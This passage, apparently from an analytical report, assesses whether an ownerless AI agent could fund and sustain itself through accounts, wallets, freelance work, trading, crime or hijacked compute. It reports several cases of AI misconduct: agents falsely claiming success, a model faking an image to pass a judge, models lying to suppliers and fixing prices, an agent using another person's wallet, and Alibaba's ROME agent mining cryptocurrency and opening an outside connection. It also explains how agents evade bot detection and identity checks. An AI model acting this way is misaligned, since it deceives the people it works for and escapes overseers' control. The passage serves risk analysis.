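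*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data, and similar data from Google, with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam estimated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam's article addresses. The OpenAI figures still suggest that agents fail many short jobs too, and that in real work the kind of task may matter as much as its length. The agents complete 46 percent of three-hour tasks. If they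 failed at a constant rate per minute, they should complete 80 percent of 50-minute tasks, but they reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

Other tests on real work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index. An independent agent wouldn't need to meet that standard, since plenty of mediocre work sells. But it would still have to make some decisions it couldn't check quickly. It could see within seconds whether its server was running, but it might take weeks to find out that its plan for earning money was bad.

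### Using websites and desktop programs

An independent agent would do much of its work on websites, but METR's main measurements provide little evidence about how well agents perform there. Two well-known benchmarks test this kind of work. WebArena gives agents tasks on working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. OSWorld has them operate ordinary desktop programs, and a script checks the result, for example whether a spreadsheet contains the right values.

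METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that in July 2025 the horizons for both were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the gap may be quite different today. Still, the result shows that a horizon measured on programming can't be assumed to apply to clicking through websites. An agent can avoid some of the difficulty because many services accept typed commands, which agents handle best, but others offer only a web page designed for people.

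Live sites are harder for agents than the copies used in benchmarks. A benchmark starts every attempt from the same state, while a live site can change between visits, for example when a company moves a button, an item sells out, or a notice covers the page. A mistaken order on a live site also spends real money, and the agent has to deal with consequences that don't exist in a copied shop. Finally, benchmark tasks have an answer and an end, but a task like "keep this account in good standing" has neither, and an agent may learn that it has failed only when the account stops working.

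An agent can also mistake a slow page for a failed one. If it submits a payment, sees no confirmation and just repeats the step, it may pay twice. It first needs to find out whether the payment went through, as a careful person would by checking the bank balance.

### How long runs go wrong

A scaffold normally keeps a log of the agent's actions, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. Someone reading the log can often find the point, long before the end, where the run went wrong.

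Memory often causes problems. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context, so on a long run the scaffold must drop or summarize old entries. A summary can turn a guess into a fact, for example by recording a payment as made when the agent wrote only that it had probably gone through. The log then shows the agent redoing finished work, looking for a file it deleted, or relying on something that an earlier entry contradicts. Comparing the text before and after each summary usually reveals where the error came in. Passing the work to a second agent with a fresh context helps with the limit, but information can also be lost in the handoff. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the largest drop in successful runs came at such a handoff.

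Loops are the easiest failure to spot. The agent tries a command, gets an error, and tries it again with a trivial change. METR's 2023 agents often ended this way. In a less obvious loop, the agent alternates between two repairs that undo each other, so consecutive log entries differ. In both cases the agent keeps spending money on tokens without making progress. A simple program can stop exact repetition, but it will miss an agent that rewords the same bad idea each time.

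False reports of success do more damage because they prevent repair. For example, an agent may report that its backup works when the log contains no test of the backup, or a failed one. AISI's models reported finishing tasks they had not started. A person in charge may check such a report, but an agent working alone stores it in memory and relies in later steps on a backup that may not work.

An agent that drifts from its goal gets no error message. Suppose an agent has to keep a small online shop running. It notices that its sales report is badly formatted, writes a program to fix the report, and then spends two days improving the program while orders go unanswered. Each step follows sensibly from the one before. Someone reviewing the agent's work has to compare each action with the original instructions to find the problem, because the agent's stated reasons refer only to the latest subgoal.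 Repeating the instructions at every step helps, but the agent still has to judge whether its current work serves them.

In some runs, the agent stops early because it declares the task impossible, calls partial work good enough, or asks a question and waits for a person to answer. These runs end with plenty of time and tokens left, which distinguishes giving up from hitting a limit, so METR checks whether a model had enough tokens. In an office, someone would notice and tell the agent to continue. If the agent has no owner, server rent keeps accruing while it waits for a reply. A few lines of code can restart the agent but can't determine whether it was right to stop.

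## Opening accounts and passing identity checks

An agent with no owner has nobody to sign up for services on its behalf, and most of what it needs online comes from companies that deal only with account holders. It needs an account with a hosting company to rent a server, and one with a bank or payment firm to receive ordinary money. Freelance marketplaces and social networks, where it might look for customers, also require registration, and nearly all of these services ask for an email address. An agent that hijacks computers can avoid some of these sign-ups, but it still can't do much ordinary buying and selling without accounts.

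Agents have much more trouble with checks meant to establish who a new customer is than with the cheaper ones that only test whether the customer is a person or a program.

### Email confirmation and puzzles

A service confirms an email address by sending it a link to open or a code to enter. This tests only whether the customer can read mail sent to that address. An agent with a mailbox can pass, but the mailbox is also an account, and may be harder to open than the account the agent needs it for.

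In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had tried to register with a public library of Python software during a security test that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the model needed an email address to register, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then got an email address another way and registered.

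Many sites also set a puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The visitor may have to read distorted text, drag a piece of a picture into a gap, or click icons in a given order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 types of puzzle, found that the best agents of the time performed far below human level. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The table gives average success rates for the three models that did best on clean pages.

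| Model | Clean page | Page with distractions | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The last two columns cover only the puzzle types that had such versions, five and eight respectively. In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the agent's recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Opus 4.6 had scored 88 percent on the same eight types without that condition. Scores also varied widely between puzzles. Five of the eight models read distorted text almost perfectly, but the best score for clicking icons in order was 56 percent. Weaker models misread the picture, mid-range models often found the right target but clicked slightly off it, and the strongest lost track of puzzles that took several moves.

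These results probably understate what agents can do now, because more capable models have come out since. Retries also help, raising a 45 percent success rate to about 83 percent with three independent tries. But the researchers wrote their own rules for checking the solving process, and a commercial system may use other evidence and limit the number of tries.

Reports about newer models conflict. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, describes how a puzzle stumped Mythos 5 when it tried to register with the Python library. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account in which the model went over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired. But Schneier had read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of an online game made of such puzzles, and found it hard to know what to believe. Both sets of reports could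 be true, since they concern different models and players of the game can work out the rules by trial and error. Mythos 5 also managed to register after the delay.

Sites also judge visitors by their network address and technical details of their browser. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up nine test sites with common defences, some of them combined, and sent six web agents to each. Two of the agents got into all nine sites with at least one of the models they ran on. An interactive puzzle kept out three of the six. Another defence, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads, stopped simple data-collecting programs but none of the agents.

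Even so, Fayolle and colleagues could tell every agent from a human visitor by combining network and browser details, and features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. The two agents that passed every check were running in a browser on the researchers' own computers. An agent with no owner, running on a rented server, would be at a disadvantage because sites treat data-centre IP addresses as more suspicious.

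### Phone numbers and payment cards

In a phone check, the service sends a code to a phone number and the customer types it in. An agent can read the code as easily as it can read an email. The check works because numbers cost money, a service can refuse a number that has already opened several accounts, and many countries require identification to buy a SIM card. Mythos 5 never received a code because it couldn't pay for a number.

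The bank that issues a payment card identifies the cardholder first, so a shop or hosting company that accepts the card relies on the bank's identity check. The bank may ask the cardholder to approve a purchase, and it can block the card later.

An agent can fill in a payment form more easily than it can get a payment card. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a site built for the experiment. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. But no bank was involved in the test, and an agent without a bank account has no card of its own. If a person lends it a card, the bank treats every purchase as that person's.

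### Identity documents and monitoring after sign-up

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and some other services ask customers to photograph an identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and then film their own face. The company, or a specialist firm it hires, checks that the document looks genuine, that the face matches it, and that a live person is in front of the camera.

Models from early 2025 failed RepliBench's identity check completely. Image generation has improved since then, but a convincing face is not enough, because the identity document has to belong to someone and the company can compare it with other records. Agents have no identities of their own, so one could pass only by using a real person's identity or a forged one. More capable models might succeed at this fraud more often. Sites that accept any name a user types in are much easier to enter, and AISI's *Incident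 Report* describes an agent that created several fake identities on such a site in July 2026.

Companies continue to monitor customers' logins, payments, complaints and use of the site after sign-up. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs by each of seven AI agents and 546 runs by 56 students, then trained a program to tell them apart. On a scale where 1 means no missed or false identifications, the program scored 0.82 when it used only technical details of the browser and 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

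Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, detected only one of the seven agents in the same study. So an agent's behaviour can reveal it, but common defences may not check for this. Detection by behaviour may also become less reliable, because future agents may act more like people. False alarms are another problem. If a behavioural detector wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, a site with a million human customers would lock out 1,000 of them.

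Monitoring matters more to an agent that depends on many accounts. Suppose it needs five, and each has a 5 percent chance of closure in any month. If the closures are independent, the chance that all five survive a year is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. The agent would need to replace accounts regularly and pass the checks again each time, possibly with a company that has already banned it. Closures may not be independent, since an agent that loses its email account can also lose the ability to reset its other passwords.

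### Why legal identity is the harder barrier

Banks in most countries must by law identify the person or registered company behind each account, so an AI agent can't qualify for one itself, even if it can complete the application. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and generally hold its developers or operators responsible instead. Progress in AI doesn't remove this obstacle, because making a model more capable doesn't change its legal standing.

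A change in the law could remove this barrier. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that people might use it to escape liability for harm their agents cause. Legal personality could also allow an agent to hold accounts in its own name.

Until then, an agent that needs a verified account has to use someone else's identity. Most simply, a sponsor can open the accounts and let the agent use them, which is legal where the services allow it. The sponsor can close the accounts at any time, and the bank or the police will contact the sponsor if something goes wrong. Aguirre's scenario is a version of this arrangement in which whoever is paying for the agent hasn't noticed it, so the agent would be independent only until someone noticed the charges.

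Someone might also sell the agent the use of their name. Banks forbid this, and it is often a crime. The seller remains the legal account holder and could empty the account, and the agent couldn't sue to recover the money. A stolen identity requires no one's cooperation, but the victim may notice and the bank can freeze the account. An agent that relied on stolen identities would have to keep committing crimes to replace the ones it lost.

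This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent could easily operate in the ordinary economy without any human involvement. It is weaker evidence against the danger, because one willing person may be enough to get an agent started and may have little to do once the accounts are open. Qu and colleagues point out that online platforms already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. But investigators can question anyone whose name is on an account. An agent that copies itself also doesn't get a new identity for each copy, so the copies must either share accounts, which makes them easier to shut down together, or find more people to open new ones.

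### Wallets that need no identity

An agent can hold cryptocurrency without telling anyone who it is. A self-held wallet is essentially a pair of keys. The private key is a very large random number, which the holder keeps secret. A program computes the public key from it, and from that the address to which others can send money. To spend the money, the holder's software uses the private key to digitally sign the transaction. The computers that run the currency check that the signature is valid and that the address has enough money, but they don't check who or what produced the signature.

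Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for a self-sustaining agent, because the currency's basic rules give nobody a way to disable them. If an agent loses its private key, it loses the money for good. It can't regain access by proving its identity, as a bank customer who forgets a password can. Anyone who copies the key can take the money, and an agent on a rented server may have to keep the key where the hosting company could read it.

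Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so investigators can trace an agent's payments from address to address even if they don't know who controls each address. The agent's identity, or lack of one, matters again when it tries to spend the money outside the currency's network.

Exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually requires an account with an exchange. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, extended its customer-identification standards to exchanges in 2019, though countries enforce them unevenly. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the largest ones can freeze the coins at a particular address without holding its private key.

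An agent could avoid exchanges by paying for what it needs directly in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues report that a growing number of services accept it for access to models and cloud computing. However, sellers can still ask for identification.

Cloud companies have generally had fewer legal duties to identify their customers than banks have. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers, but under a rule like this, an ownerless agent could also face an identity check when it rented a server, even if it paid in cryptocurrency.

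Such a rule couldn't cover every provider in the world, and it wouldn't stop a verified customer from handing an account to an agent. It would probably work best for the large machines that leading models need, because relatively few companies rent them out and each customer spends a lot. An agent built on a small model would have many more providers to choose from. Qu and colleagues suggest also watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, which could catch some agents that use someone else's name.

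### Agents as customers

Some companies try to keep agents out, but others want them as customers, since a site that turns away an agent sent to buy groceries may lose the sale. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, attributes the blocking to security rules, confusion with programs that copy a site's content, and deliberate choice. *The next hurdle for AI agents* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that Amazon has chosen to block Meta's agent, Muse, while human-verification prompts at Walmart, one of the companies working with Meta, have accidentally blocked agents. Meta, Walmart, the payment company Stripe and others are now developing an open standard for agents that deal with businesses.

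Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme that some bot-detection companies have begun to support, uses digital signatures to show a site whose agent is making a request. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs part of each request with the matching private key. The site can check this signature, which is much harder to fake than a name in the request. Wang and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary, so a malicious operator can leave its agent's requests unsigned.

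Payment schemes for agents differ in whether they identify anyone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign a digital record of what the agent may buy. Shops and payment companies can check this record, which links the purchase to the user even if the user is away when the agent pays. Visa and Mastercard have announced schemes that also link an agent's purchases to a cardholder. With x402, a site responds to a request by stating a price, and the agent pays it, typically in a stablecoin, without first opening an account. Qu and colleagues mention AP2 and x402 together as ways for machines to pay without human involvement, but only AP2 is designed to show on whose behalf the machine is paying.

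An agent with no owner can't sign in through schemes that link agents to known owners. It can still get into a site if it can leave its requests unsigned and visit as a person would. Sites can't turn away every unsigned visitor, because their human customers don't sign requests. The schemes may help sites keep out more of these agents, because once legitimate agents can identify themselves, a site loses less business by blocking unsigned visitors that behave like programs. Requiring people to prove they are human would keep out even more, but could reduce people's anonymity online.

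These schemes could also help an agent whose owner has stopped paying attention. Someone who signs a broad permission and forgets about it leaves the agent with a working identity and a way to pay. Spending limits and expiry dates reduce that risk, and the owner or the payment company can cancel the permission. Payments from a self-held wallet need no one's permission, so schemes like x402 do more to help agents that have no owner. For now, such an agent benefits only where sellers accept these payments without checking who is paying, and the most important sellers for it are those that rent out compute.

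## Earning money and paying for compute

An agent with a wallet or a borrowed account still needs money to keep coming in. Qu and colleagues express self-funding as a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is the average revenue it can expect over that period. The costs on the right are inference, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and costs together. An agent can finish a paid job and still lose money on it by using too many tokens, so you can't tell from its success rate alone whether it could support itself.

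### What it costs to run a model

The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, follows from its size:

memory = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 GB. One with 700 billion weights at 8 bits takes up 700 GB. Developers often release weights at 16 bits, and users round them to fewer bits to save memory, which somewhat reduces quality. The machine also needs room for the text the model is working on, which can take many more gigabytes when the agent's history is long. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. That makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may use different weights.

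The small model fits on one 24 GB gaming graphics card. The large one needs a data-centre server, such as one with eight graphics processors (GPUs) of 141 GB each. In 2025, the card commonly rented for around 30 cents an hour and the server for around $22, though prices varied widely. GPUs have since become more expensive to rent. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reported in June that rental costs had risen 38 percent. If that increase applies to both machines, they now cost about 40 cents and $30 an hour. The budget below uses those estimates and assumes modest spending on everything else.

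| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 billion at 4 bits | 700 billion at 8 bits |
| Memory for the weights | 15 GB | 700 GB |
| Rent per hour | $0.40 | $30 |
| Rent per day | $9.60 | $720 |
| Tools, storage and fees per day | $2 | $10 |
| Total per day | $11.60 | $730 |
| Number of $200 jobs needed | One every 17 days | Nearly four a day |

On a rented machine, one bill covers both inference and hosting, and a failed attempt wastes hours the agent has already paid for. The agent also needs savings, because it can run out of money even if it breaks even on average. Suppose the small-model agent starts with $200, enough to run for 17 days, and gets a $200 job every ten days on average. Its average income is well above its costs, but if jobs arrive at random, it has about an 18 percent chance of getting none in those 17 days and losing its server.

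A hosted agent pays by the token instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The 100-step run described earlier, which uses five million input tokens, would cost about $42. Providers commonly give a 90 percent discount on text they have already processed, which would lower the cost to about $7.

Real coding jobs can be cheaper. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1's 63 runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.20 each, and 58 of them succeeded. The typical run took 5.4 minutes, so an agent doing such jobs around the clock would spend roughly $300 a day. Udinmwen reports that heavy users of coding agents at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day, while Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1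 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations.

Hosted models can be cheap because many customers share each machine. Suppose the $30-an-hour server writes 50 tokens per second when one agent uses it, and 2,500 per second in total when a hundred do. A million tokens then cost $167 for the lone agent and $3.33 for each of the hundred. So an agent that rents its own server to avoid depending on a model company may pay fifty times as much for the same work. A hundred copies of an agent could share a server and pay about 30 cents an hour each, but they would all stop if the hosting company closed the account they shared.

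Agents are already fairly good at turning money into useful compute. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on processors and data for building a model. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend. The testers supplied the money, so the results show only how well agents spend it.

### Freelance work

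The most direct evidence about earning comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent can do a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, including animation, architectural drawings, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects and kept 240. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

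An agent receives a client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators compare it with a professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. When the test launched, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Almost half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon.

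By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's published comparisons, cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Any argument that agents can't earn money because they fail 97 percent of freelance jobs is out of date.

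The index also limits an agent's spending on each attempt, which allows a rough test of the break-even condition. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the average fee per accepted project that an agent would need to break even if it always spent the full amount. In the table, Fable 5.2 is assumed to have the same limit as Fable 5.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Spending limit per attempt | Fee needed per accepted project |
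|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $360 |

At the average fee of $633, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even and Fable 5 would lose money, although clients would accept Fable 5's work nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.2 would make a clear profit. At the median fee of $200, all five would lose money. Profit therefore depends on whether an agent can do the higher-paying projects or mainly the lower-paying ones. These cost estimates are probably too high, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most attempts would not reach. But they leave out the marketplace's commission, the hardware the agent works on, and the time spent bidding for jobs it doesn't get.

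People also found the projects for these agents, checked that the instructions were complete and, in the 2026 tests, supplied a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client, which an independent freelancer could hardly avoid. Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

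An agent with no owner would also have to judge its own work before sending it, and agents are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge that can't operate the design software well won't notice the difference. A second agent that criticised the first agent's work improved the results, but it missed some of the same flaws.

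Even with a success rate of 41.3 percent, an agent that took any available job would disappoint about three clients in five. Those clients could refuse to pay, leave bad reviews or complain to the marketplace, which could close the agent's account. The agent would do better to specialise. When the index launched, agents succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos, advertising images, written reports and data retrieval. Job length is a poor guide to which work to accept, because success rates in the index did not fall as projects took people longer. Time horizons measured on software tasks are therefore of little use in predicting which freelance work an agent could sell.

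### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as managers, built Vending-Bench to test whether agents can run a business for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

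In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines on the same simulated street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 a day, enough to rent the small model's graphics card but not the large model's server.

The earnings might also cover a hosted model. A Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, and the agent can see at most 69,000 tokens of history at once. At Fable 5.2's prices, running the model for a year of simulated trading would cost at most about $7,300. If the competitive version uses a similar number of messages and tokens, the winner could have covered the cost of running its model. But the winner had a vending machine in a busy location from the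 first day and paid almost nothing to keep it there.

Some of the winner's income came from cheating. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol had started the dishonesty by proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, Claude Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still underperformed. These results show that agents will cheat when they have the opportunity, but cheating may be less profitable in a real market, where suppliers can stop delivering and competitors can complain to the authorities.

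Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a small shop with real goods and customers, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude could research suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money in its first phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to mistakes and to discounts that customers learned to exploit. The shop did better in its second phase, after the team introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles for agents. Because the team made these changes together, nobody can tell how much the newer model contributed.

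The shop depended on people throughout. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves, many of the customers worked for Anthropic, and between the two phases people diagnosed what had gone wrong. An independent agent would have had to survive the first phase's losses and work out how to fix the problems itself.

Andon Labs has since tested agents in other physical shops. One agent, Mona, closed business deals, held events and made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (between $4,000 and $5,000), before the costs of goods, premises and staff. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. These experiments are better evidence that an agent can do most of a manager's office work than that it can support itself by doing so.

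### Trading and cryptocurrency

Trading seems to suit agents because it requires no customers and happens entirely through software. Qu and colleagues list several research projects on agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency. In late 2025, the firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Two made a profit, and the other four lost more than a quarter of their money. Nof1 also supplied the instructions and the connection to the market, and the contest lasted only a few weeks. Because each model had only one account, the results could reflect either skill or luck.

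A trader also needs capital. To pay $11.60 a day from investment returns of 10 percent a year, the small-model agent would need about $42,000. The large-model agent, at $730 a day, would need about $2.7 million. An agent that began with a few hundred dollars would have to take enormous risks to cover its costs from returns, and would probably lose everything.

Some agents have acquired large sums on paper because people bought a cryptocurrency associated with them. MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue* reports that a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent a stranger about $250,000 worth of its own coin after a software error. If the bot could have sold the coins at that price, the money would have rented the small model's graphics card for decades. Coins like these have value mainly while people find them amusing, so the income depends on fame, which few copies of an agent could share.

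### Two hundred dollars from blog posts

Qu and colleagues cite one case that seems to come close to self-funding. An agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through an online platform, or about $1.19 an hour over 168 hours. At the claimed cost of $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, that would leave a surplus of about $32 a week.

The two figures come from different systems, so the surplus is hypothetical. The $1 covers only the cost of running the model, and the agent would also have to pay for tools, storage and fees. Even without those bills, a 16 percent drop in income would wipe out the surplus. The money also came through a platform, which would normally pay an account holder it could identify. A platform that noticed one account publishing 2,000 posts a week might well decide they were spam.

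However, it may be better to compare the agent's earnings with the cost of writing its posts than with an hourly running cost. If each post took 1,500 tokens, 2,000 posts would take three million tokens, which would cost $120 at Fable 5.2's output price and far less with a cheap model. A small model on a rented GPU could have done the work for about $67. The $200 the agent earned that week therefore plausibly covered its running costs. It is less clear whether the agent could have kept earning $200 a week without a person to replace its account or find it a new line of business.

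### Competition

If an open-weight agent can do a job, anyone else can run the same model and offer to do it too, and customers can run the model themselves. The price then tends to fall towards the cheapest supplier's costs, and an agent with no owner is unlikely to be the cheapest supplier. It pays more for compute if it doesn't share a server. It also has no established reputation and, without legal standing, can't sue a customer who refuses to pay. The fees in the Remote Labor Index are what clients paid people, so they overstate what an agent could charge once many agents offer the same work.

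Some freelance work may keep its value despite competition. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. But these projects often combine several kinds of work, and a person who uses AI can do the parts an agent can't.

An agent also has some advantages. It only has to cover its running costs, can work at any hour, and can move into a new market before others notice it. A single small-model agent needs only $11.60 a day, which it might earn in a neglected online market. A thousand copies, each with its own card, would need $11,600 a day, or about $4.2 million a year, and would compete with one another for customers. A thousand copies of the large model on separate servers would need about $266 million a year. Competition is therefore a much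 stronger reason to doubt that a self-funding population could grow than to doubt that one frugal agent could survive.

### Crime

A criminal agent needs victims rather than customers, so it avoids much of this competition. Fraud, theft and extortion already bring human criminals large sums, and RepliBench's agents sometimes persuaded simulated people to send money. One successful crime can also pay for a long period of operation. A theft of $100,000 would cover the small model's budget for more than 23 years, or the large model's for about four and a half months.

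Crime also raises an agent's risk of being caught, which the break-even condition doesn't include. An agent that runs on a few dollars a day may attract little attention, but one that steals gives banks and investigators a reason to find it. Whether crime is profitable for an agent therefore depends on how long it can use the money and its machines before someone stops it.

Agents have taken digital money without permission, though the known example involved nothing of value. Slashdot's *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum to Finish a Coding Task* (2026) describes a model that used someone else's wallet during internal training. The wallet held test currency, which developers use to try out software. OpenAI said the model had acted on its own judgement of the likely harm instead of getting the account holder's permission. The model was trying to complete an assigned task and had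 no need to support itself.

### Taking compute instead of buying it

An agent can also avoid almost all of its hosting costs by hijacking other people's computers, but it keeps each machine only until the owner notices. Many of these computers would be of little use for running a capable model. Even a thousand office computers with enough memory in total would run a large model very slowly, because they would have to exchange data constantly over the internet.

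Intruders have long used hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for new coins. Mining earns money from processor time without customers or contact with anyone. AI tools have given these intruders another way to get access to computers. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious add-ons for agents can trick users into running mining software. In such cases, people are using agents to steal compute for themselves.

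Mining cryptocurrency on rented hardware is rarely profitable. If a GPU could earn more by mining than it costs to rent, its owner could mine with it instead of renting it out, or other miners would bid up the rent. Miners may have bid up rents this way in 2026 with a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Uko cites a study estimating that Pearl's network was using the equivalent of 320,000 gaming cards when rental costs jumped. Someone who doesn't pay for the processors can make money even when mining earns very little, which is why an agent's access to its developer's hardware matters.

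An agent in training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had such access. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built the agent model ROME, reports that Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the alert times with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to it.

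According to the team, the agent diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The paper attracted little attention until March 2026, when Axios and other outlets reported the case. The Axios article, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), presented cryptocurrency as a way for agents to enter the economy.

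The case is good evidence that mining can begin on a developer's machines without anyone asking for it, but weaker evidence that an agent wanted money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which may have led the agent to mine in pursuit of a reward. That explanation is incomplete, because the team didn't explain how mining could have helped with a coding task. The agent might also have run outside code that contained a miner. The logs, as the team describes them, show that the agent started the process, but not what it was trying to achieve.

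ROME may not have been responsible. A commenter quoted in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* noticed that the incident appears in the paper's section on preparing data, although the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The team collected training examples by running several scaffolds with different language models, so one of those models could have done it. ROME has 30 billion weights, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), which makes it the size of the small model in the budget above. If ROME was responsible, this behaviour doesn't require a leading model.

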